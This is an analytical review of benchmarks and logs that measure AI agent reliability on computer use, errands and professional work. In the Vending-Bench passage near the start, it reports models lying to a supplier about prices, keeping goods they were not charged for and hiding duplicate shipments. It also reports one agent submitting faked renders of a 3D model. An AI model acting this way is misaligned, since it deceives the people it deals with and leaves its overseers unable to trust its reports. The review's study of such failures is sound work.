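Skeptics object to leaving agents alone for days because they may fail without anyone noticing. A crashed program is easy to notice, but a failing agent may go on producing sensible text. In its worst run on the first Vending-Bench, o3-mini stopped using its tools properly and instead typed out what it was about to do. It wrote about 1,300 messages that look fine individually, saying that it was moving on to the next day, without anything happening.

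A good final score can hide failures too. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 cut the prices it had really paid by about a fifth and presented the lower figures to a new supplier as its previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its own notes. All of this probably raised the models' bank balances, which are the only thing scored. Andon Labs discovered it only by reading the models' reasoning and emails. It counted a false price as a lie only when the true price was in front of the model or the reasoning showed that the model had made the number up on purpose. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark in which agents run vending machines at several sites, also makes the point that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

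Some silent failures are easy to catch. An alarm that went off after three days without a sale would have exposed most of the breakdowns in the first Vending-Bench. Tests expose errors in a compiler, and requiring a person to approve purchases exposes bad ones. But somebody has to guess in advance what could go wrong, and few people would have thought to set an alarm for letters to the FBI. The skeptics' objection is strongest where nobody has specified what correct work looks like, as in much office work.

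Carlini's compiler builds Linux, and arguments about error rates don't change that. But one impressive project is limited evidence of how often agents succeed, because published projects are selected. If agents succeeded at one such project in ten, a company that tried ten would still have about a 65% chance of at least one success to write about. Carlini's account is unusually useful because he gave the cost and the defects, but even he could not say how often another team would get as far with a different program.

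## Tests of operating a computer

Carlini's agents worked on text files and had tests that exposed their mistakes. Most office work happens in windows, menus and web forms, so an agent doing it has to use a computer much as a person would. In 2025 Patel and Karpathy both said agents did this badly.

### How an agent uses a screen

In one task from OSWorld, the best-known test of operating a computer, a user asks for copies of the last two slides in a presentation. Working from a screenshot of the open file, the model finds the thumbnails of the two slides, estimates their position, and replies with a click at those coordinates. It checks the next screenshot to see that it selected the right slides, chooses the menu command that duplicates them, and checks again. Some scaffolds also supply the accessibility tree, the text that operating systems provide to describe buttons and fields to screen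 readers.

An agent can identify the correct item on the screen and still fail because of a small error in position, as *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes of AppAgent, a smartphone agent. ScreenSpot-Pro tests only how accurately a model can point to items in screenshots. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), reports 92.7% for that model and 76.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Most misses do little harm because the next screenshot shows them and the agent can click again. If every miss ended the task, even GPT-6 Astra would get through 30 such clicks only about one time in ten.

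One of Patel's reasons for expecting slow progress, that an attempt can take two hours, has little force for short jobs such as OSWorld tasks, which typically take a person two minutes.

### OSWorld and its human baseline

*OSWorld* (Xie et al., 2024) presents 369 tasks that an agent performs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer running real programs. Most researchers leave out eight that need a Google account. Each task starts from a prepared state, such as an open spreadsheet. When the agent stops, a script inspects the machine and passes the task only if the result matches a target, regardless of how the agent got there. About 8% of the tasks are impossible by design, and the agent passes those by reporting that it cannot do them.

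Epoch AI reviewed every task and found most of them simple. It cites an analysis that puts the median at six actions, such as clicks or text entries. A typical task is to fill the background of an open image with green. One of the longest, at 104 actions, is to mark multiple-choice exams and enter the results in a spreadsheet. College students completed about 72% of the tasks, while the best agent in 2024 completed about 12%.

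By the time of Epoch AI's review, the best agents had reached almost 70%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was an early system to beat the students' 72%, with a score of 75.0% listed by LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, though another system may have passed 72% sooner. That score is on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version that the OSWorld team released in July 2025. R&D World (2026) gathered later scores on this version from the companies' own documents. In June they ranged from 78.7% for GPT-5.5 to 85.4% for the best Claude model.

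The OSWorld team also keeps a leaderboard of results it has verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of it from August, lists Claude Fable 5 as completing 86.0% of tasks in a single run, without an accessibility tree or a separate channel for running code. A specialized system, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, led the full leaderboard with 90.2%.

These comparisons with people are inexact because the students attempted the 2024 tasks, and the July 2025 update changed most of the instructions and scoring scripts. Some of the students' failures presumably came from faulty tasks that the team has since repaired, so people might do better on the corrected set. GPT-5.4's three-point lead is therefore weak evidence that it outperforms people, but Fable 5's 14-point lead is harder to attribute to faulty tasks.

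### Tasks that need little clicking

Epoch AI found that an agent could complete about 15% of the tasks with typed commands alone. In another 30%, it could replace much of the clicking with commands and short programs. One task, for example, is to fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this on the screen, but an agent can write a few lines of Python, and the scoring script accepts the result. Agents with tools for running code score considerably higher on the official leaderboard. Epoch AI also saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for editing spreadsheets even when its scaffold lacked such tools.

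Still, clicking must account for much of the progress. Even if Fable 5 passed every task in the 45% that need little use of the screen, it must also have passed about three-quarters of the rest to reach 86% overall. This estimate is rough because the team has kept changing tasks since Epoch AI sorted them.

Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, a rate it considers normal for benchmarks of this kind. In one, the user asks the agent to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet, and the scoring script accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. In another, the user wants a hire car from the 10th to the 11th, and the script fails any agent that doesn't choose noon on both days, although the user gave no times. About another tenth of the tasks depend on live websites, which change. These faults can raise or lower a score, so they don't show that agents are worse than reported,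 but differences of a few points near 90% mean very little.

Agents also still make clicking errors. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses language models, calibrated against people's judgments, to decide which ones an agent has met. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Dong lists mistaken clicks and actions unrelated to the subgoal among the failures. An agent that takes an unexpected but valid route might lose credit for subgoals it skipped, so the lower score may overstate the errors.

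### OSWorld 2.0

In June 2026 the same laboratory, XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, published a much harder test, *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026). Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the tasks in the first version. Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 actions per task, compared with about 30 on the first version. Patel's argument about long attempts applies to these tasks.

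In one of them, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow a guide in PDF form, fill in an old-fashioned reimbursement site, match receipts in an email account with charges in a bank account, and find the employee's details in an earlier claim. An email that arrives while it is working can change what it should claim, and it should ask the user about any conflicting evidence. A language model with a limited set of facts plays the user. The researchers run their own copies of the websites, so the sites do not change from one test to the next.

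At launch, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, finished 20.6% of the tasks at about $72 each, and GPT-5.5 finished 13.0% at about $25 each. Agents did much better on shorter tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished between 20% and 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. None of the models that Yuan and colleagues compared by task length finished a task that takes people more than about two and three-quarter hours.

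Yuan and colleagues concluded that the agents failed by forgetting conditions the user had set, missing messages that arrived midway, guessing when they should have asked, and stopping without checking the result, and seldom because they were unable to click or write code. They did worst on tasks that required them to infer unstated information and keep it up to date. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from or repairing mistakes. The classification of failures is based on reading a limited number of runs, but it agrees with the vending-machine tests, where most agents also failed to check a false belief.

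Some runs did harm that the main score does not count. One agent could upload a project to a code-hosting site along with a secret key left in a file. Another detected that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left, downloaded 372 MB of audio, and filled the disk.

### Full completion and partial credit

The 20.6% is the share of tasks an agent finished entirely. OSWorld 2.0 also reports partial credit. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and the agent earns credit for each one it passes. Scripts check the final state of the task against these checkpoints, and language models judge a small part of the score. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) states that a task counts as complete only if its score is exactly 1, while the partial score is the average score across all 108 tasks.

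Suppose two agents each file ten expense claims, and each claim has ten equally weighted checks, such as the right amount, the right account code and all the receipts. One agent files three claims perfectly and passes no checks on the other seven, so its full-completion and partial scores are both 30%. The other passes nine checks on every claim but always enters the wrong amount, so its partial score is 90% and its full-completion score is zero. Most employers would prefer the agent that filed three correct claims, because all of the other agent's claims need correcting before anyone can pay them.

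For the same reason, OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra cannot be compared with the 20.6% at launch. The 72.6% is a partial score, and Opus 4.8's partial score was 54.8%. The two partial scores come from different tests, because OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access, from a revised August release. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of response times, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. OpenAI gave no full-completion score for either model.

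A system can earn more partial credit while fully completing fewer tasks. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6's partial-credit score rose from 33.9% with a medium amount of reasoning to 41.5% with the maximum, but its full-completion score fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task.

The two measures are easy to confuse. In *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, Cross (2026) described the 73% score of Sai, an agent made by the company Simular, as a success rate and inferred that Sai could do about three-quarters of such tasks without human help. According to Steel.dev, which tracks published scores, Sai finished 28.25% of the tasks. Steel.dev ranks systems by partial credit because that measure separates them better, while Epoch AI charts full completion, which is closer to what a user would want to know.

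If Sai had a 73% chance of passing each checkpoint, independently of the others, it would pass all 27 on about one task in 5,000. It finished more than one in four, so its errors must be concentrated in some of the tasks. When errors cluster this way, LeCun's formula is too pessimistic about long tasks.

### Full-completion scores since the launch

The newest scores come from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard kept by Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 44.33% full completion, but the same model also appeared further down with 31.43%, at the same settings and with no explanation. The table gives these results next to others that Steel.dev records.

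| System | Full completion | Partial credit | Who ran the test, or where the score appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard, higher entry |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard, lower entry |
| Simular's Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular |
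| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Yuan and colleagues, June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, tasks without internet access |

The 13-point gap between the two entries for Opus 5 is larger than most of the differences between models. It may arise because the June and August releases differ in both tasks and grading. Vellum, a software company, quotes a third figure for Opus 5, 39.6%, from Anthropic's tests. Comparing one model's lowest figure with another's highest could make almost any company look like the leader.

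Progress since June is still clear, because even the lower entry for Opus 5 is about 1.5 times Opus 4.8's score. In the higher entry, the agent more than doubled the launch score in five months but still left more than half the tasks unfinished. It earned about 60% of the credit on those unfinished tasks, so it typically fails after doing much of the work, by getting something wrong or leaving something out.

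OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the model's results on professional work and coding but none on OSWorld 2.0.

### Work on live websites

Many jobs people want done, such as booking a trip, happen entirely in a web browser. BU Bench tests agents on 100 tasks on live websites, including searches, forms, PDF files and pages that change as the user acts. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 80% of the tasks, 12 percentage points more than GPT-5.5, the next best. The run cost $580.87, or almost $6 per task.

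Browser Use makes both the benchmark and the software that connected the model to the browser, so nobody independent has confirmed the figure. Live websites also change, as they do for some OSWorld tasks, so the same test may be easier or harder next year. With those reservations, the result is similar to those on desktops, where agents complete most short tasks but fail a substantial minority.

OS-Omni, a benchmark published on 27 November 2026, tests agents on long tasks across websites, phones and three desktop operating systems. Ellis (2026), in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks*, reports that agents were well behind people at finishing long tasks and that their performance varied by platform.

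### Which claim still stands

Agents complete most short desktop tasks, including most of those that require real use of the screen, so it is wrong to say that they cannot operate a computer. Karpathy's remark in October 2025 that agents "can't do computer use" was too strong if he meant tasks like these. But he was describing an agent that could replace an employee, and OSWorld 2.0 is a better test of that.

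The evidence still supports the narrower claim that agents cannot dependably finish desktop work that takes a person an hour or more. Patel's example of filing someone's taxes has most of the features that Yuan and colleagues found hardest for agents, including facts scattered across accounts, questions the agent should ask, and a final form that is either right or wrong. Patel expected long attempts to be the obstacle, and that has held up so far, although scores are rising quickly.

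An agent that finishes 44% of such jobs could still save its user time if it reported accurately which ones it had finished. Agents that stop without checking their work cannot do that reliably, so the user has to check every job.

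## Reliability when the same task is repeated

An agent that finishes 44% of its jobs may finish the same jobs on every attempt or a different 44% each time. The score is the same in both cases, but a user can learn which jobs not to give the agent if it always fails at the same ones. If the failures vary, the agent can fail at a job it finished before.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs and tries each task three times. If it has a 90% chance on every task and the runs are independent, it will succeed all three times on 0.9³, or 73%, of the tasks. If it always fails on the same tenth of the tasks and always succeeds on the rest, that figure is 90%. With ten runs per task, the two figures are 35% and 90%. Real agents usually fall somewhere in between. Neither the average success rate nor METR's 80% time horizon, which also pools runs of different tasks, shows where.

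### All-runs success

All-runs success is the share of tasks an agent completes in every one of several identical attempts. *τ-bench* (2024), a simulated customer-service test by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, introduced the measure as pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. Coding benchmarks had often reported pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits code because a programmer can run the tests and keep the version that works. An agent handling a customer's refund request gets only one attempt, so the shop cannot pick the best of several.

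In τ-bench, the task and the database stay the same from run to run, and only the wording of the simulated customer's and the agent's messages varies. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate of its all-runs success over k attempts is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent that succeeds in six runs out of eight, for example, has 56 possible sets of three runs, of which 20 contain only successes, so its three-run score on that task is 36%. Every set of three contains at least one success, so its pass@3 is 100%.

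### Four dimensions of reliability

All-runs success mixes ability with consistency, because an agent that cannot do a task at all will also fail to do it three times in a row. Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure the two separately. They took four dimensions of reliability from the engineering of aircraft, nuclear plants and cars:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs turn out alike.
- Robustness is whether the agent copes with broken tools, changed data formats and reworded requests.
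- Predictability is whether its confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows.

Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 26 airline requests from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves web browsing and files. The researchers ran each model on each task five times, then reworded the instructions, changed the data formats and made tools fail.

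Accuracy climbed steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability, an average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because averaging would hide rare disasters.

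Progress looks slow partly because of how Rabanser and colleagues define consistency. For each task, the score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. It is 1 when the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 when half succeed, so an agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score. The least accurate agent on the tracker completed 16.7% of its tasks and scored 0.80, while the most accurate completed 80.0% and scored 0.85. Anyone who needed the work done would see a much bigger difference between them. The definition keeps rising accuracy from hiding erratic behaviour, as Rabanser and colleagues intended, but it makes "reliability has hardly improved" sound worse than it is.

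The results on predictability are more troubling. The researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. In recent models, average confidence came closer to the average success rate, but the ratings help a user decide which jobs to check only if they are higher for successes than for failures. The most accurate agent on the tracker rated a success higher than a failure about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best agent by this measure did so 75% of the time.

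Many models gave different results when Rabanser and colleagues reworded a request without changing its meaning, although the same models handled broken tools well. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a task, so its runs vary more.

The study's first version gave a consistency score of zero to any task with mixed results, so its consistency figures were too low. The researchers later found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file on the test machine or from copies online, and they blocked access to both. They used only one scaffold per benchmark and only 26 airline tasks.

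### A hundred everyday errands

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on errands such as choosing a restaurant, answering a clinic or checking a freight bill. Its 100 tasks were derived from more than 10 million requests that users of AI assistants had agreed to share. Each task comes with a workspace of typically nearly 200 files, which may include outdated records and phishing emails. The study tested twelve models in five scaffolds at three levels of reasoning effort and repeated each task three times under the same conditions, for a total of 53,100 runs. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for the task.

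The table shows some of the results, averaged over scaffolds and effort levels. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of a model's successful runs that came from tasks it passed all three times.

| Model | Attempts passed | Tasks passed all three times | Successes that repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.5% | 48.8% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 61.9% | 47.0% | 76% |
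| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 58.7% | 44.8% | 76% |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 47.4% | 26.0% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 47.0% | 29.4% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 21.1% | 7.5% | 36% |

Even the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 62.5% of its attempts, and it passed fewer than half of the tasks all three times. It failed 24.9% of the tasks all three times and had mixed results on another 26%. If it had had a 62.5% chance of passing each task, it would have passed 24% of them all three times and failed only 5% all three times, so its failures are concentrated in certain tasks. About two-thirds of its failed runs were on tasks it failed every time, although it might occasionally pass some of these if given more than three attempts.

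Results were similarly inconsistent in a test on macOS. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks across 25 applications. The best combination of model and scaffold solved 85.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts and 58.6% all four times, so it solved about 27% in some attempts but not all.

Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap*, a skeptical essay, collects more scores of this kind. On a banking version of τ-bench, GPT-5.5 passed about 37% of single attempts and passed 21% of tasks on all four attempts. On TaxBench, a set of tax problems, GPT-5.5 Pro passed about 78% of single attempts but passed only 29% of tasks on all five attempts. The 29% figure equals 0.78⁵. Either the failures on TaxBench were spread evenly over the tasks, unlike those in the other tests, or someone calculated the figure from the average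 by assuming that they were.

### What the scaffold changed

Averaged over models, pass rates differed little among the five scaffolds, from 42.9% in Anthropic's Claude Code to 45.2% in OpenClaw, whose foundation led the study. For a single model, the choice of scaffold could matter a great deal. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 54.7% of tasks all three times in OpenAI's Codex but 37.7% in Claude Code. It was therefore consistent on fewer than half of the tasks on average, but on more than half in Codex.

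Two scaffolds can also produce nearly the same average pass rate but different consistency. Muse Wonder Full passed 48.7% of attempts in OpenClaw and 49.4% in Codex, but passed 24.3% of tasks all three times in OpenClaw and 31.3% in Codex. The study cannot explain the difference because the scaffolds vary in their prompts, tools and software all at once. It also leaves out the scaffolds that many consumers use. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, a summary of TechCrunch's report, notes that Koc and colleagues did not test the companies' own consumer products, such as Meta's Muse.

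### How strict the grading was

Some failures in ShellBench are minor. In one task, the user asks for a restaurant for a dinner and for the files that settled the choice. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email confirms that it is booked for a private event that evening. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right place, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they did not name the required files. The user had asked for the files, so these are real failures, but few people would call an agent unreliable for them in the way they would if it booked a closed restaurant. When Koc and colleagues removed the criteria about naming sources and handling outdated information, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 62.5% to 74.7%.

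The grader was inconsistent too. GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model and one of those being tested, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. When Koc and colleagues had it grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. Errors like these lower the all-runs success rate more than the average success rate. If a grader wrongly failed 5% of correct submissions, an agent that never made a mistake would pass 95% of attempts but only 86% of tasks three times in a row. ShellBench's all-runs figures are therefore probably somewhat too low.

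### Safety failures

Agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of all runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 9.4% of its runs. Some of these failures would cost money. In 40.3% of attempts at a freight task, for example, the agent recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. Others are closer to omissions. On the tasks chosen for public release, agents most often broke the requirement to make sure someone could collect a child from school, and an answer that did not mention the pickup also failed it.

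Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% still failed a safety requirement. A user who checked only whether the task was done would have missed these failures. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that the pass/fail criteria do not measure how much harm a failure would cause.

### Buying reliability with retries and checks

Defenders of agents reply that a user can run a job several times. How much this helps depends on how the user picks the right answer. ShellBench's figures imply that GPT-6 Astra passed about 15% of tasks exactly twice in three attempts and about 11% exactly once. If a perfect checker chose among the attempts, it would find a correct one on 75.1% of tasks, at an estimated cost of $3.30 for three attempts. Majority voting would give the right result on about 64%, barely more than the 62.5% from a single attempt. Voting worked for MAKER because its model was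 nearly always right on each move, whereas GPT-6 Astra passed only about half of its attempts at the tasks where its results varied.

An automatic check is much more useful than a majority vote among repeated runs, but some tasks don't have one. Programmers can run tests on code, and a program can compare an invoice with an order, but the only way to check whether a dinner plan suits four people is to read the plan and the messages it was based on.

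### Human error

People are inconsistent too. The students who set OSWorld's human baseline failed more than a quarter of its mostly simple tasks. ShellBench has no human baseline, so it doesn't measure how often a person would meet every criterion three times in a row. Many people would probably forget to list their files.

Offices have long had ways to catch human mistakes, such as requiring a second signature on payments, and employers could put agents under the same controls. They would then have to weigh the cost of the controls against what the agents save. An employee usually remembers a past mistake, but an agent that starts each run afresh will not unless its scaffold stores the lesson.

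### Uses that tolerate failure

Rabanser and colleagues accept that many uses do not need high reliability. Coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because a programmer reviews the work before it takes effect.

Whether an agent is worth using often depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose an errand takes a person 20 minutes, and they check the agent's version and start from scratch if it is wrong. With a 62.5% success rate, the agent saves time on average only if checking takes less than 12.5 minutes (62.5% of 20). Checking a short email takes seconds, but checking a tax return may take nearly as long as preparing it. An agent that could identify its own failures would remove much of the need for checking, which is why the poor results on predictability matter so much.

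### How much of the claim holds

Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between what an agent can do and what it does dependably has held up well. The best model in ShellBench can complete three-quarters of the errands, but it completes only about half of all the errands every time. Rabanser and colleagues would not accept even a 90% success rate from an agent acting alone if its failures were unpredictable. The same evidence supports Marcus, who also expected agents to stay unreliable. The critics are less right that erratic behaviour is the main cause of failure. About two-thirds of GPT-6 Astra's failures are on tasks it consistently gets wrong, and making it steadier would not fix those.

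It is hard to say how fast the gap is closing. Only the Princeton study follows models over time, and it found slow progress, though its measures give little credit for doing more tasks correctly. ShellBench compares models at a single point in time, and the more accurate ones also tend to repeat their successes more often. There is a mathematical reason to expect that to continue. An agent that passes 95% of independent attempts must pass at least 86% of tasks three times in a row, however its failures are distributed across tasks, and at 99% the minimum is 97%. Higher accuracy will therefore close most of the gap on short tasks repeated a few times, but it will not by itself enable an agent to recognize its failures or make the remaining ones harmless.

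## Agents on real work

Two kinds of evidence come close to showing an employer how an agent would do on the employer's own jobs. In a test, researchers give an agent an assignment that a professional has already completed and compare the results. A log records what agents did for people who were actually using them. Anthropic's office shop provided a small example, and OpenAI and Google published much larger logs in the autumn of 2026.

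### Paid freelance projects

Upwork is a website where clients hire freelancers for jobs such as animation, architectural drawing and data analysis. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers there and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After filtering and adding some work from elsewhere, they had 240 projects, each with a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few much larger projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

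An agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three people independently compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority finds the agent's work acceptable.

In October 2025 the best agent, a general-purpose product called Manus, completed six of 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. GPT-5 completed four. Manus's six were worth $1,720 in total, out of about $144,000 for the whole set, so they were cheaper than average. The judges found that about 46% of the agents' submissions were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupt or unusable files. Some videos ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and in one set of drawings a house looked different from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues traced many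 failures to agents that could not check their own work, especially when checking meant inspecting a building design or playing a game. Most of the successes were in audio, images, writing and simple data graphics.

By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had raised the best score to 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. People still judged the work against the professional's, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* from the Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale AI.

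Fable 5's score covers only 218 projects, because US export controls interrupted the test. If it had failed all of the other 22, it would still have scored 14.6%. The comparison with 2025 is less secure, because some of the improvement came from a new scaffold and the budget. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese summary of the results, describes how a second agent in the scaffold plays a demanding client, opens the files, checks them against the brief and sends the work back for repairs. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project and the other models up to $50. The median project cost $200, so an agent that spent the full $150 would save a client little on the cheaper jobs.

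The Center also tried to replace its human judges with AI but could not. The AI judges ranked the models in roughly the right order, but they overstated GPT-5.5's automation rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and only someone who opened the 3D model could see that its shape was wrong.

The index leaves out jobs that require talking to the client or working in a team, which probably makes it easier than freelance work in general. But it also leaves out back-end programming (work on the parts of software that users don't see) because the judges could not easily evaluate it on their platform. Agents do relatively well at programming, so that omission probably lowers their scores.

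METR's time horizons depend on agents failing more often at tasks that take people longer. 新智元 reports that this pattern did not hold in the Remote Labor Index. A likely reason is that the projects need such different skills. An agent may do better at a long data report than at a short animation.

### Assignments from 55 fields

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a project led from the University of California, Berkeley, contains 1,490 tasks based on work that more than 250 professionals had already done. The tasks come from 55 fields, including law, finance and manufacturing, and would take a person hours to weeks. Sun said the team wanted to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026).

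Sun and colleagues wanted tasks such as moving a running cheetah from one video into another, which requires the agent to track the animal, cut it out of its background, combine the two videos and match the colours. Applying a colour filter would have been too small a task. Programs do most of the scoring by comparing the agent's files with the expert's. Many tasks also have a condition the agent must meet to score at all. For example, the agent gets zero if its cutting path for a machine tool would cause a collision, however accurate the rest of the path is.

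PYMNTS reported in July 2026 that the best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, had completed 26.2% of the tasks. A later version of the paper gives 24.0% for that system and 22.0% for Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code. These scores come from about 150 public tasks, a tenth of the collection. Sun and colleagues keep most of the other tasks private so that developers cannot train on them.

The paper divides the public tasks into three levels. GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 38.1% of the easiest level, 22.7% of a level that covers every field, and none of the 38 hardest tasks. Sun and colleagues describe the hardest level as tasks on which most agents score nothing, which makes the zero less striking. Scores with partial credit were much higher, as on OSWorld 2.0, at 64.7% for the easiest level.

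Sun and colleagues also classified the failures of one system, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and found that in about three-quarters of them the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach. They concluded that agents lacked professional knowledge more than the ability to carry out steps. About a third of the tasks call mainly for graphical software, such as a design program, but the agents often wrote short scripts instead. These findings do not fit well with the argument that long jobs fail because small slips accumulate, since an agent that starts with the wrong method fails even if it makes no slips afterwards.

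Neither test measured how well a second professional would do. The Remote Labor Index uses the freelancer's work as the standard, so people score 100% by definition, although another freelancer with the same brief would sometimes produce something the judges liked less. The scores measure how often agents match one competent person's finished work, a stricter standard than most employees face.

### OpenAI's records of its own researchers

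OpenAI's staff use agents to write code, start and monitor training runs, and answer technical questions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reported how often these agents succeeded between January and July. A second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published on 18 November, extended the figures to October. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

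The Center for AI Safety had people mark the work, whereas OpenAI used an AI classifier. According to the September post, the classifier, itself an agent, sorted the tasks into successes and failures wherever it could find evidence of the outcome. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome stayed uncertain and grouped the rest by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. It has since updated the method. All of the figures come from OpenAI, and outsiders cannot check them against the records.

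The classifier may overrate the agents' work, as the Center's AI judges did. The error is probably smaller here, because research tasks usually leave better evidence than an animation does (code runs or crashes), but OpenAI's September post gives no estimate. Leaving out uncertain outcomes could also make the agents look better than they are, since they tend to do worst on vague tasks without a clear result. Requests that nobody could have fulfilled make them look worse than they are.

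Changes in what researchers delegate could matter more than either, and OpenAI warned that they may explain part of the rise (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026). Success varies greatly with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two that the Russian site iXBT took from the same report, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

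| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

Suppose monitoring made up one in ten delegated tasks in March and four in ten by October, with code for running models making up the rest in both months. The overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without the agents getting better at anything. These proportions are invented, but in a September post OpenAI singled out technical help and monitoring as uses that had grown notably since January, and those two uses have the highest success rates in the table.

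This kind of illusion probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because newer models also improved on fixed tests such as OSWorld 2.0 during 2026. Researchers may have given agents harder work as they came to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement. Separating these effects in the logs would require OpenAI to publish success rates over time for each kind of work.

The researchers value the agents highly even though more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks fail. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who had a 2024 model. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October. But staff complained of low-quality output, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that seems finished can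 contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to correct. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention.

### A horizon of 16 minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam used these logs to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it badly overstate what agents can do in practice. He calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Google had published a chart much like OpenAI's when it announced its Gemini 4 Argon model, but the chart covers only one period, so it shows no trend.

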